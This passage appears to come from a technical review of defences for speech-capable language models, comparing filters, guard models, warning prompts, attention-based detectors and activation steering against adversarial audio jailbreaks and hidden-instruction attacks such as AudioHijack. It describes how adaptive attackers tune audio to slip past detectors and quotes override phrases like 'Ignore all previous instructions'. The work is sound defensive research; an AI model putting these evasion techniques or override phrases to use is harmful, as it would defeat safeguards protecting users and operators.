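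*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested three simple filters. The first, smoothing, averages each sample with its neighbour. If an attacker's change alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 from one sample to the next, the average is zero and the change disappears. At 16,000 samples a second, a 200-hertz tone takes 80 samples to complete one cycle, so its neighbouring samples are nearly equal and averaging hardly affects it. The second filter, resampling, converts the recording to 14,000 samples a second and back, which removes everything above 7,000 hertz. The third adds random noise, which moves the recording away from the exact values the attacker computed.

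The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over four open models. The last column is for a protective signal, explained below.

| Attack | No defence | Noise | Smoothing | Resampling | Protective signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, with a computed noise after the request | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave variant, with the change added to the whole recording | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 7.8% |
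| Computed sound before the request | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Repeated rewording by a language model | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 36.0% |
| Written examples of harmful answers | 18.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 10.9% |

The filters clearly weakened the three attacks that use computed sound but did almost nothing against the other three, which rely on words that a filter is designed to preserve.

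Sound filters need only simple arithmetic on each sample, so they should add almost no delay, but they make speech somewhat harder to recognise. Qwen2-Audio got 6.9% of words wrong without a filter, 7.9% with resampling, 8.7% with smoothing and 12.1% with added noise.

Even a perfect filter still leaves the plain harmful request, which a model with weak safety training may answer. Against Llama-Omni, AdvWave succeeded 78.1% of the time with no defence and 54–57% of the time with each of the three filters. Kang and colleagues found that Llama-Omni answered 52.3% of plain harmful requests. The filters therefore seem to have removed most of the attack's effect, and the remaining successes seem to be due to the model's weak safety training.

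### Protective signals

Jin and colleagues' own defence, ALMGuard, reduced AdvWave's success rate against Llama-Omni to 2.9%, far below the rate for plain requests. It adds a signal that makes the model more likely to refuse, computed using the attackers' method but with a refusal as the target response.

The four models first convert sound into a mel spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each of a series of frequency bands (128 in the main experiments) at each moment. Jin and colleagues look for one pattern of changes $\delta$ to this grid that works on many attacks:

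$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\big[L\big(f(M(a(x))+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max|m\odot\delta|\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is an attack applied to it, $M$ produces the spectrogram, and $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The mask $m$ is 1 for the bands the defence may change and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the changes band by band.

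The mask protects ordinary speech recognition. For each band $f$, the researchers calculate how strongly a small change affects refusal, $g^s_f$, and transcription, $g^a_f$, then keep the bands with the highest ratio $g^s_f/g^a_f$. If the two effects are 0.6 and 0.1 in one band and 0.8 and 0.8 in another, the ratios are 6 and 1. The first band is the better choice, although changing the second would do more to trigger a refusal.

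Qwen2-Audio got 8.7% of words wrong when the signal was limited to 48 of the 128 bands, compared with 26.9% when it could use all of them. Qwen2.5-Omni needed all 128 bands to resist attacks through wording, and the average score for its answers to harmless questions fell from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10. Jin and colleagues judged usefulness by transcription and answer quality, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from refusals. Because the signal is designed to trigger refusals, the rate at which models refuse harmless requests would be the most informative measure of lost usefulness.

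The researchers computed the signal from 50 spoken requests and three of the attacks. The operator then adds the same signal to every input, which causes negligible delay. Computing the signal requires access to the model's parameters, so a customer of a closed model would depend on the provider to do it.

Across all six attacks, the signal reduced the average success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. The 4.6% given in the abstract for "advanced" attacks made for audio models matches only the AdvWave row. The signal also worked against the computed sound played before the request, even though the researchers had not used that sound to calculate the signal. Persuasive wording still succeeded 36.0% of the time.

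### Attackers who allow for the defence

An adaptive attacker can account for the filter when computing the adversarial sound, as Yakura and Sakuma did with room echoes. When Jin and colleagues did this with AdvWave on Llama-Omni, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the three filters and two warning prompts. Smoothing even made the attack stronger than it was with no defence. The researchers suggest that optimising the sound against a distortion makes it more robust.

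ALMGuard did only slightly better. The ALMGuard paper reports that the defence reduced the adaptive attack's success rate, originally 78.1%, by 11.9%. The attack therefore still succeeded about 66% of the time if the reduction is in percentage points, or 69% if it is a share of the original rate. The paper calls this strong robustness, which is hard to accept when an attacker who does not know about the signal succeeds only 2.9% of the time.

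Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that low risk on their examples implies low risk on new attacks. The theorem applies to a signal chosen independently of the examples, but they computed their signal from those examples. It also assumes that future attacks will statistically resemble the examples, and an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

### Transcribing first

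Transcription is a more drastic filter because it keeps only the words. In a cascaded system, a recording altered to act directly on the language model has no effect unless it also makes the speech recogniser produce a wrong transcript. An attacker can still target the recogniser, as Carlini and Wagner did, or tamper with it before it is installed.

Transcribing audio before it reaches the language model does not stop persuasion, story framing or a false claim in a voicemail, because these are all in the words. Harmful requests disguised with pitch changes or noise also get through if the recogniser can still transcribe them, and the model then has to refuse the plain request. In *AHELM*, GPT-4o refused about as often from transcripts as from audio, so transcription offers little protection against ordinary jailbreaks.

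Some operators use the transcript only for a text filter and still send the sound to an end-to-end model, which leaves them open to hidden-audio attacks. If an altered recording still transcribes as "How's the weather today?", the filter passes it as harmless, but the model receives the altered sound. Transcribing the audio protects against these attacks only if the operator also withholds the sound from the language model.

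*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of transcribing speech and then filtering the text. First, the two steps take about 250 to 320 milliseconds, although a cascaded system already needs the transcript, so the text filter would add only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Second, the transcript loses whispering, stress and traces of synthetic speech. Third, recognition errors, such as "transfer 1000" becoming "transfer 100", carry over into the safety decision. The researchers work for Emvo, which develops an alternative.

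Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, tested attacks that text filters handle poorly. They partly overlapped harmful speech with harmless speech, put sounds of violence or sex behind an innocent sentence, or had two voices discuss something dangerous. The accompanying typed question was harmless on its own, such as a request to explain how to make the device mentioned in the discussion.

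A text filter that checks only the typed question cannot detect these attacks. A filter that also receives a transcript of the audio could catch the dangerous discussion, because the transcript would contain all its words. The filter would still miss the background sounds, and it might miss the overlapping speech if the recogniser transcribed only the louder voice.

### Guard models

A guard model classifies the input before the main model answers. If it labels the input harmful, the application returns a fixed refusal and the main model does not run. The guard needs no access to the main model, so it also works with closed models.

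Ranjan and colleagues built VoiceSHIELD, a guard model, on the encoder of a small version of Whisper. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors, which the guard averages into one. A small network with about 130,000 parameters converts that average into a probability that the speech is malicious, and the application compares the probability with a threshold. Whisper's decoder transcribes the speech in parallel. Classification takes 45 to 60 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, 90 to 120 on a mid-range one and 250 to 300 on a laptop processor.

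In its developers' own test, VoiceSHIELD missed 7 of 300 malicious recordings and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. The test was easy because voice actors recorded everything in English in a studio, and the safe and malicious recordings differ greatly in wording. The safe ones contain requests like setting a timer or telling a joke, while the malicious ones contain commands like "Ignore all previous instructions" or demands for a password. A text filter might therefore do as well as VoiceSHIELD, but the researchers do not compare the two on the same recordings. Four of the seven misses had background noise, and the one false alarm involved a non-native accent and overlapping speakers.

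Averaging dilutes short harmful passages. If a passage takes up 3 seconds of a 30-second recording, it contributes only a tenth of the average. Ranjan and colleagues present this as a strength because the guard ignores brief disturbances, but it also gives an attacker a reason to surround a harmful request with harmless talk.

SALMONN-Guard processes speech, other sounds and any accompanying text together. Yang and colleagues made it by training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Omni on 8,545 harmful and 1,828 harmless examples. It either labels a recording or answers a harmful request with a refusal. On the researchers' test set, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safeguards on, and about 20% of the time with SALMONN-Guard.

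In the tests with overlapping speech and background sounds, the model had to judge whether a recording was suitable, for instance, to play to a five-year-old. An attack counted as successful if the model approved, so these failures are errors of judgement, not harmful actions. All the recordings in the test set are harmful, so a guard that rejected everything would have scored a 0% attack success rate. SALMONN-Guard was trained on more than four harmful examples for every harmless one, so it could plausibly lean towards rejection. It also requires running a second large model on every input, which takes far more computation than VoiceSHIELD.

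Feng and colleagues describe OMNIGUARD, a lighter design by Verma and colleagues in which a small network classifies vectors that represent text, images or sound. Feng and colleagues did not include OMNIGUARD or SALMONN-Guard in their experiments.

### A guard and a warning prompt against the same attacks

A warning prompt is the simplest defence to install because it is only text in the model's instructions. Feng and colleagues wrote one that tells the model to respond to spoken requests for harmful guidance with a brief refusal and a safe alternative. It also tells the model to answer harmless requests normally, including historical or fictional ones on sensitive subjects.

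They tested this prompt and VoiceSHIELD separately on the ten open models and the attacks described earlier. The first seven rows give attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal attack | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
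| Signal variation | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Varied delivery | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include the plain requests. For the five attacks alone, they would be 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

VoiceSHIELD almost eliminated literal attacks, which contain commands like those in its training examples. Story framing tells the model to take on a role, which may be similar enough to a training example like "You are now in developer mode" for the guard to catch many of the recordings. Plain harmful requests contain no such commands, so they resemble the training examples less. The guard blocked 46% of the 87 unmodified requests that none of the models answered, or 40 of the 200 requests in the test. Judging by the rise in refusals, about 15 of these were harmless and about 25 were harmful. The test included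 100 plain harmful requests, so the guard probably let three quarters of them through.

This largely explains why varied delivery remained so successful. It changes the voice and often the language of the request but adds no suspicious commands. VoiceSHIELD's training data was all in English, and most of these recordings were in other languages. The attacker also had up to 20 tries, so the guard had to block every version that would have worked. If three versions of a request would work and the guard had an independent 50% chance of blocking each, at least one would get through seven times out of eight.

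In Feng and colleagues' test, the guard increased refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points, whereas it flagged only 0.15% of safe recordings in its developers' test. Feng and colleagues' harmless requests often touch on subjects like drugs, fraud or violence, while the developers' safe examples are about milk and the weather. A bank's customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the 13.6-point rise suggests, although someone reporting a fraud might use many of the same words as someone planning one.

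The warning prompt worked much better against every attack except the literal one. Unlike the guard, it relies on the main model's existing ability to recognise harmful requests, in any language that model can process. It adds no separate processing step and produced shorter refusals. But the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer them.

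The prompt reduces some models' usefulness more than others'. With it, the average success rate of attacks on Fun-Audio-Chat fell from 17.7% to 4.3%, while the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 14% to 26%. MOSS-Audio-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 12% to 59%. In a few cases, the prompt seems to have made attacks more likely to succeed. Dilution, for example, succeeded against Voxtral-Small 50% of the time with the prompt and 39% without it. Operators should therefore test a prompt on each model before relying on it.

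Jin and colleagues found similar side effects with two prompts from earlier work on text models. One reminds the model to be responsible, and the other shows it two examples of refusals. In a transcription test, Qwen2-Audio got 33.1% of words wrong with the first prompt and 15.8% with the second, compared with 6.9% without either. The researchers think the model was refusing to transcribe ordinary speech. Lyra-Base, another model they tested, transcribed almost as well with the prompts as without them. *SARSteer*, which proposes changing the model's internal activity instead, also reports that warning prompts cause models to refuse harmless spoken requests.

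### Defences against a hijacked recording

A guard model, or a model given a warning prompt, can recognise the harmful request in a jailbreak, but AudioHijack's recordings contain no such request in words. Chen and colleagues found that defences adapted from text did poorly against these recordings. They tested the defences on recordings made for undefended models, so an attacker who knew about a defence might do even better.

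They used a prompt to warn the model that a recording can carry hidden instructions, gave it a normal example and an attacked one, and told it to ignore anything injected. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. The drop was larger only when the attack aimed to make the model refuse harmless requests or deliver phishing links.

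The contrast with Feng and colleagues' prompt makes sense, because that prompt relies on the model judging a request it can understand, and a hijacked model has no spoken command to judge. AudioHijack's recordings also work with many different user requests, so a warning is more text for them to override.

In self-checking, the application gives the model the user's instruction and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer reflects an injected command. This caught 28% of attacks and falsely flagged 4% of harmless cases. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 recordings were attacks, it would flag 28 attacks and 396 harmless recordings, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

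The model was better at spotting openly malicious answers. It almost never caught refusals to help or false claims that the recording was empty, since an honest assistant might say either. Self-checking also requires a second run of the model, which the agent has to wait for before it speaks or makes a tool call.

Token masking looks for attacks in the way the model reacts to missing sound. The detector hides some of the audio tokens and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, $p$ and $q$:

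$$D=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before masking and 0.85 and 0.15 afterwards, $D$ is about 0.02. If masking instead changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, $D$ is about 0.54. The detector relies on masking affecting altered and ordinary recordings differently.

Chen and colleagues measured this with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Token masking achieved 0.71 to 0.85 and did better when it hid fewer tokens. The researchers' explanation is that the model is so confident about the altered audio that masking has less effect.

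Despite an AUC of 0.85, the lowest equal error rate was 21%. At the threshold that gives this rate, the detector would catch 79 of the 100 attacks in the example above and falsely flag 2,079 of the 9,900 harmless recordings. Each check also requires running the model again on the masked input.

The last test used distortion to detect attacks instead of removing them. WaveGuard, designed for speech recognisers, distorts a recording and compares the transcripts before and after. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times, while an attack's computed change may stop working, which would make the transcripts differ. Audio-language models do not always produce a transcript, so Chen and colleagues compared the models' next-token scores instead. They tried four distortions: rounding the samples, resampling, filtering and rebuilding the sound from a simplified model of speech. All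 four had an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing.

They suggest that such distortions leave AudioHijack's echo-like changes largely intact and that the scores are too unstable to compare. The instability may have as much to do with their adaptation of WaveGuard as with the attack. Chen and colleagues excluded changes hidden by louder sounds from their stealth comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filters could remove them.

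## Defences that read or change the model's internal activity

Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested against AudioHijack looked for signs of the attack in the sound, the answer or the model's probabilities, and did poorly. Their most successful detector reads the model's attention weights instead. Other researchers change the model's internal activity while it answers, or train the model to resist attacks on its own. All three methods need access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model can use them only if the provider installs them.

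### How the attention detector works

AudioHijack's recordings draw the model's attention away from the user's request, partly because the attack's loss contains a term that rewards this. Chen and colleagues plotted the effect in Voxtral-Mini. The user's words received clearly more attention weight than an unaltered recording, but slightly less than a recording altered for a single request using the attention term.

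The detector turns this shift into a decision in four steps.

1. As the model writes its answer, the detector records how much attention the answer's tokens pay to the recording and how much they pay to the user's request. It does this separately for every attention head, the part of a layer that computes one set of weights.
2. For head $h$ in layer $l$, it subtracts the second amount from the first: $d_{l,h}=W^{\text{audio}}_{l,h}-W^{\text{user}}_{l,h}$. A model with 30 layers of 32 heads would give 960 such differences.
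3. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces this long list with a few weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the variation between recordings.
4. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, separates the harmless recordings from the altered ones with a straight boundary.

Suppose that a model had only three heads, with these invented weights:

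| Recording | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20 | 0.21 − 0.22 = −0.01 |
| Altered | 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13 | 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 | 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01 |

The first two differences rise together and the third barely changes, so PCA would roughly average the first two. The average is −0.20 for the harmless recording and 0.125 for the altered one. After training on many such examples, the classifier might put its boundary near −0.04 and flag any recording above it.

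The real shift is much smaller when averaged over the whole model. In the main experiments, the attention term raised the recording's average share of attention to only 1.5%. An average over hundreds of heads can hide large changes in a few of them, which is a good reason to keep the heads separate.

In Chen and colleagues' test, the attention detector caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. This is far better than token masking, which had an equal error rate of at least 21%. The detector doesn't need a second run of the model because the model already computes attention weights, although software built for speed often discards them. It does need part of the model's answer, so the application has to hold back any tool call until the check finishes.

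### False alarms when attacks are rare

The precision of 0.98 depends on how many harmless recordings were in the test, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If there were 1,000 harmless recordings and 1,000 altered ones, the detector would have caught 930 of the altered recordings and, at that precision, wrongly flagged about 19 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.9%.

Suppose that an agent processes 100,000 recordings, ten of which are hostile. The detector would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 1,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. If the test instead had ten harmless recordings for every attack, the same precision would imply a false positive rate of 0.19% and about 190 false alarms. Estimating an operator's workload therefore requires knowing how many hostile and harmless recordings the test included.

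Even 1,900 false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only made the agent ask the user to confirm an action. About one recording in 50 would then lead to an unnecessary question. Blocking those recordings would be much harder to justify. An operator could also move the classifier's boundary to get fewer false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks. Chen and colleagues report precision and recall at only one setting, so it's unclear how many more it would miss.

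### Training on the attack it has to find

AudioHijack was an unusually easy attack for the detector to catch. The attack optimises its audio to draw the model's attention, and the researchers trained the detector's classifier on AudioHijack examples. They did not test it on other attacks, such as WhisperInject or Ziv and colleagues' attack on the encoder.

Their plots suggest that some attacks would be harder to detect this way. When they altered a recording for a single request and left out the attention term, the model's attention looked much like it does for an unaltered recording. Such recordings often fail when the user makes a different request, but an attacker who sends a voicemail to an agent that always summarises voicemails can guess the request fairly well.

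The published description also omits which model the researchers used and how they divided the recordings between training and testing. The split matters because the main AudioHijack experiments paired each altered recording with 100 different requests. If some of those pairs were used for training and others for testing, the classifier could have learned to recognise particular recordings. A stricter test would use recordings, target responses and carriers that were all absent from training.

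Harmless requests probably differ in how much they make the model attend to the recording. Transcribing a recording word for word requires the model to draw on the sound throughout its answer, while identifying it as music or speech does not. An operator whose customers mostly want transcripts might therefore see a different false alarm rate from the one in the test.

A more basic difficulty on a phone line is distinguishing the recording's tokens from those of the user's request, without which the detector can't subtract one amount of attention from the other. This is easy when a user types a question about an uploaded file. If the user speaks the request and plays a voicemail into the same microphone, other software would have to separate the two first. If the caller is the attacker, there is no legitimate request to compare with. The detector therefore suits agents that fetch or receive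 audio files better than agents that only answer calls.

### An attacker who holds back

Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows that the defender reads attention. This attacker lowered the minimum share of attention for the recording, $\kappa$, from 0.015 to 0.01. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, but the detector became much less reliable. The calculations in the last three rows of the table assume equal numbers of harmless and altered recordings in each test.

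| | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Implied false positive rate | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Caught, out of ten attacks in 100,000 recordings | about 9 | about 7 |
| False alarms in the same 100,000 | about 1,900 | about 7,700 |

The attacker gains a lot from this exchange. Suppose the original attack succeeds with 90 of 100 recordings and the adaptive one with 80. If the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often, about 6 of the original attacks succeed undetected, compared with 25 of the adaptive ones, about four times as many.

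The rise in false alarms is odd, because changing the attack does not change the harmless recordings. With the same classifier and harmless recordings, a recall of 0.69 would have come with a precision of about 0.97, not 0.90. The researchers may have retrained the classifier on the adaptive attack or used different harmless recordings. If they retrained it, the recall of 0.69 applies to a defender who already has examples of the new attack, and a detector trained only on the original attack could miss more.

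This adaptive attacker was also fairly mild, because lowering $\kappa$ weakens the reward for attracting attention but doesn't make the attention look normal. A more determined attacker could penalise any departure from the attention pattern of harmless recordings. This may work only up to a point, because recordings computed for many requests attracted more attention even without the attention term. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability, and recommend combining attention with other signals. They tested only one point on that trade-off, so the recall of 0.69 may not be the worst case.

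### Reducing attention to the recording

Hidden instructions compete with the user's request for the model's attention in typed documents as well as in audio. Chen and colleagues adapted several of their other defences from work on text, but they cite no earlier attention detector when presenting theirs.

A defender could also limit the recording's weight. In the earlier three-token example, the altered hum had a weight of 0.67, the bank's rule 0.24 and the caller's question 0.09. If the software capped the hum at 0.20 and split the remaining 0.80 between the other two in their original proportions, the rule would get 0.58 and the question 0.22.

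The cap would be easy to apply but would also affect honest users, because a model must attend to a recording to transcribe it. The review by Feng and colleagues covers several ways of changing a model's internal activity, but none that reads attention or changes attention weights. Chen and colleagues did not test a cap either, so it remains unclear how much protection one would give and how much it would harm ordinary listening.

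### Replacing the activity that an attack disturbs

A layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, units that each produce a number called an activation. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tried to undo attacks by correcting the activations that the attacker's noise had changed most.

To create the attacks, the researchers first had a speech synthesiser read 246 harmful requests aloud, then computed noise to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni had refused all the requests without the noise, but with it the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni.

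To find the sensitive neurons, they compared each neuron's activation $A_i$ for the original recording $x$ and the altered one $x+\delta$, averaged over the $L$ positions in the input:

$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big|$$

If a neuron's activations are 0.2 and 0.5 for the original recording and 0.9 and 0.1 for the altered one, the average absolute difference is 0.55. The researchers ranked the neurons by this value and changed only the top few per cent. One method, activation patching, replaces the disturbed activations with those from a clean version of the recording. The researchers also tried setting the activations to zero and adding a constant to them.

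The table gives some of the results for Qwen2-Audio. A language model scored the usefulness of Qwen2-Audio's answers to ordinary questions about audio on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of words Qwen2-Audio got wrong when transcribing clearly read speech.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Usefulness | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Weak white noise added to the sound | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
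| Noise-reduction software alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.7% |

The table's results for patching come from two different systems. For the second column, which shows how many attacks the patches stopped, Djanibekov and colleagues took the clean activations from the original recording, before they had added the noise. An operator never has that recording. For the last two columns, which measure usefulness, they approximated the clean version with noise-reduction software, as an operator would have to do. The table therefore doesn't show that a single system can stop nearly every attack with almost no loss of usefulness.

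The researchers chose this arrangement to separate the effect of the patch from the quality of the noise reduction. It also makes success more likely, because a model whose activations all came from the original recording would be answering the original request, which it refused every time. The experiment doesn't show how many attacks the patch would stop if the activations came from noise-reduced audio instead.

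That software alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so patching adds little protection. The main attraction of patching is that it may preserve usefulness better, but it requires three times as much computation, plus the noise reduction.

The measure of success is also lenient, because it counts an attack as stopped if the answer contains none of a list of phrases that signal agreement, even if the answer is nonsense. By this measure, adding a constant to 0.1% of the encoder's neurons stopped every attack, but the model then got 86% of words wrong in clear speech. Djanibekov and colleagues point out this weakness, so they tested usefulness separately.

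Patching also assumes that the neurons an attack disturbs most are the ones that make it work. *SPIRIT* provides some support for this, since choosing the most disturbed neurons produced a strong defence with fewer changes than choosing neurons at random. A later study by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, gives reason for caution. They examined the AdvWave variant that adds its change to the whole recording, again on Qwen2-Audio, and removed the attacker's change from one frequency band at a time. The attack was more likely to fail when the removal caused a large shift in the model's representation of the recording, and this association was stronger in the later layers. But when they patched one layer at a time, they could not identify a layer that caused the jailbreak.

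Chen, Kim and colleagues also found that removing an attack's change to the recording from just the highest of eight frequency bands cut its success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%. But in a small test with 20 requests, they recomputed the attack, restricting it to a random half of the recording's grid of times and frequencies, and it succeeded 86% of the time on average. An attacker who knows what a defender will remove can apparently work with what is left.

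This matters for *SPIRIT* because its attackers computed their noise against the undefended model. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defence holds against an attacker with full access to the model, but that access matters less if the attacker doesn't use it against the defence. Jin and colleagues' simple sound filters also did well until the attacker accounted for them, so patching needs to be tested against an attacker who accounts for it before anyone relies on it.

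### Steering towards refusal

Steering makes a certain kind of answer more likely by adding the same vector to the model's internal activity for every request. The operator doesn't have to alter the sound or retrain the model. *SARSteer* uses a vector that makes refusals more likely and tries to remove the part that would also affect harmless requests.

The researchers gave the model 100 harmful spoken requests, each with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." At each layer, they averaged the activity separately for each case and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, $v$, represents the effect of the refusal sentence.

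They then collected the model's activity for 100 harmless requests and used PCA to find the ten directions in which it varied most. If the matrix $U$ contains these directions, the vector they add is

$$v_{\perp}=v-UU^{\top}v.$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and the harmless requests vary only along the first coordinate, the subtraction leaves (0, 4). The researchers add a tenth of the remaining vector at every token of the answer, which pushes the model towards refusal but should not move it along the directions in which harmless requests differ.

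They tested the method on pairs of similar requests, for example how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. These are harder than most harmless requests because the wording is so close. To score the pairs, they used a balanced refusal rate:

$$\text{balanced refusal rate}=\tfrac12\big[R_{\text{harm}}+(1-R_{\text{safe}})\big],$$

where $R_{\text{harm}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. This is not the benign refusal rate used elsewhere. A higher value is better, and a model that refuses everything gets 50%, as does one that refuses nothing.

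For each model, the table compares steering with the warning prompt that best suppressed harmful answers to these requests. Usefulness is again a score from 1 to 10 on general questions about audio.

| Model | Defence | Harmful answers to the paired requests | Harmful answers in a separate jailbreak test | Balanced refusal rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 51.6% | 48.8% | 70.2% | 7.43 |
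| Qwen2-Audio | Warning prompt (FSD) | 12.0% | 19.0% | 63.2% | 7.31 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Steering | 10.8% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 7.53 |
| Kimi-Audio | None | 15.6% | 17.0% | 61.4% | 7.20 |
| Kimi-Audio | Warning prompt (AdaShield) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52.6% | 6.72 |
| Kimi-Audio | Steering | 10.0% | 11.0% | 88.8% | 7.10 |

On Qwen2-Audio, steering prevented slightly more harmful answers than the prompt did and was much better at distinguishing between the paired requests. On Kimi-Audio, the prompt prevented more harmful answers than steering did, but its balanced refusal rate was close to that of a model that refuses everything.

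The balanced rate isn't enough to work out how many harmless requests the steered model refused. Before steering, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful requests and 21.6% of the harmless ones. A balanced rate of 80.0% only means that the two refusal rates were about 60 points apart after steering. The model could have refused 60% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, which would be a clear improvement for customers. It could also have refused 100% and 40%, which would nearly double the needless refusals.

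Removing the directions common to harmless requests seems to help. Without that step, steering prevented about as many harmful answers but had a lower balanced refusal rate. The results changed little when the researchers used ten examples instead of 100, so an operator would not need much data to set up the steering. They also changed little when the researchers varied the number of directions from 5 to 45.

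*SARSteer* derives its vector from typed text because two vectors computed from speech had failed. The first pointed from the average activity for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones, and adding it raised the rate of harmful answers on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 84.0%. The researchers attribute this to the wide gap between the model's representations of harmful and harmless speech. A simpler explanation is that adding this vector makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one inside the model, which should make refusal less likely. Foo and Lee weakened refusals in a similar way when they removed the direction that separates the two kinds of request. The simpler explanation doesn't account for the second vector, which pointed from answered to refused requests and raised the rate to 90.8%.

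The tests in the table used harmful speech and jailbreaks, but not audio computed specifically to attack the steered model. An attacker who has the model's parameters could account for the added vector when computing such audio, because the vector is another fixed part of the model.

### Steering back to the user's request

Making the model refuse more often would not help against most hijacked recordings, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself, such as reading out an advertisement. One of AudioHijack's misbehaviours is refusing a harmless request, which this kind of steering could encourage.

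Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, therefore looked for a direction that separates following the user from following someone else. They combined a user's question about a recording with a recording that contained a different spoken instruction. They then appended either the correct answer to the user or the answer the attacker wanted, and recorded the model's activity at the last token. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that calculates

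$$P(a)=\sigma(w\cdot a+b),$$

where $a$ is the activity, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability that the model is following the attacker. The vector $w$ points towards following the attacker, so adding a multiple of $-w$ should push the model back towards the user.

The probes were almost perfectly accurate in most layers of Kimi-Audio, as they were in a model for images and video. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models internally represent which instruction they are following. The accuracy alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two classes also contained different answers. A probe could have separated the classes partly by detecting whether an answer was about the recording or responded to an unrelated task.

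The steering experiment is more convincing. Pushing the model's internal activity in one direction made it follow the user more often, and pushing in the other direction made it follow the attacker more often. The effects were largest in layers 8 to 18. A strong enough push towards the user reduced the attacker's success to zero for sound, images and video, but the model then answered fewer of the user's questions correctly than it did when there was no attack. An even stronger push did further damage.

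The full *ARGUS* system is designed to avoid this loss. Lu and colleagues found that several independent directions could separate the two behaviours, so they could choose one that does less harm to ordinary answers. The system also adjusts the strength of the push for each input, applies it only after a detector finds signs of an injection, and checks the answer afterwards. They report an almost perfect defence that preserves much of the model's usefulness.

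For audio, this result applies to a fairly simple attack. A synthetic voice spoke the injected instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the recording, so a listener would have heard it. In the final tests, the instruction was always to ignore other instructions and print some random strings. The researchers also assume that the attacker has no access to the model's parameters.

They argue that the defence should generalise because every injection, however the attacker delivers it, ends with the model following the wrong instruction. This is less certain for AudioHijack, which makes the model write the attacker's words without first giving it an instruction to follow. Finding out whether the same direction would correct this behaviour requires a new experiment, preferably with an attacker who accounts for the steering when computing the attack.

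### Training the model to resist

Training changes the model's parameters, so the operator has nothing to add while the model is running. In adversarial training, the developer computes attacks on the model and trains it to respond safely to them:
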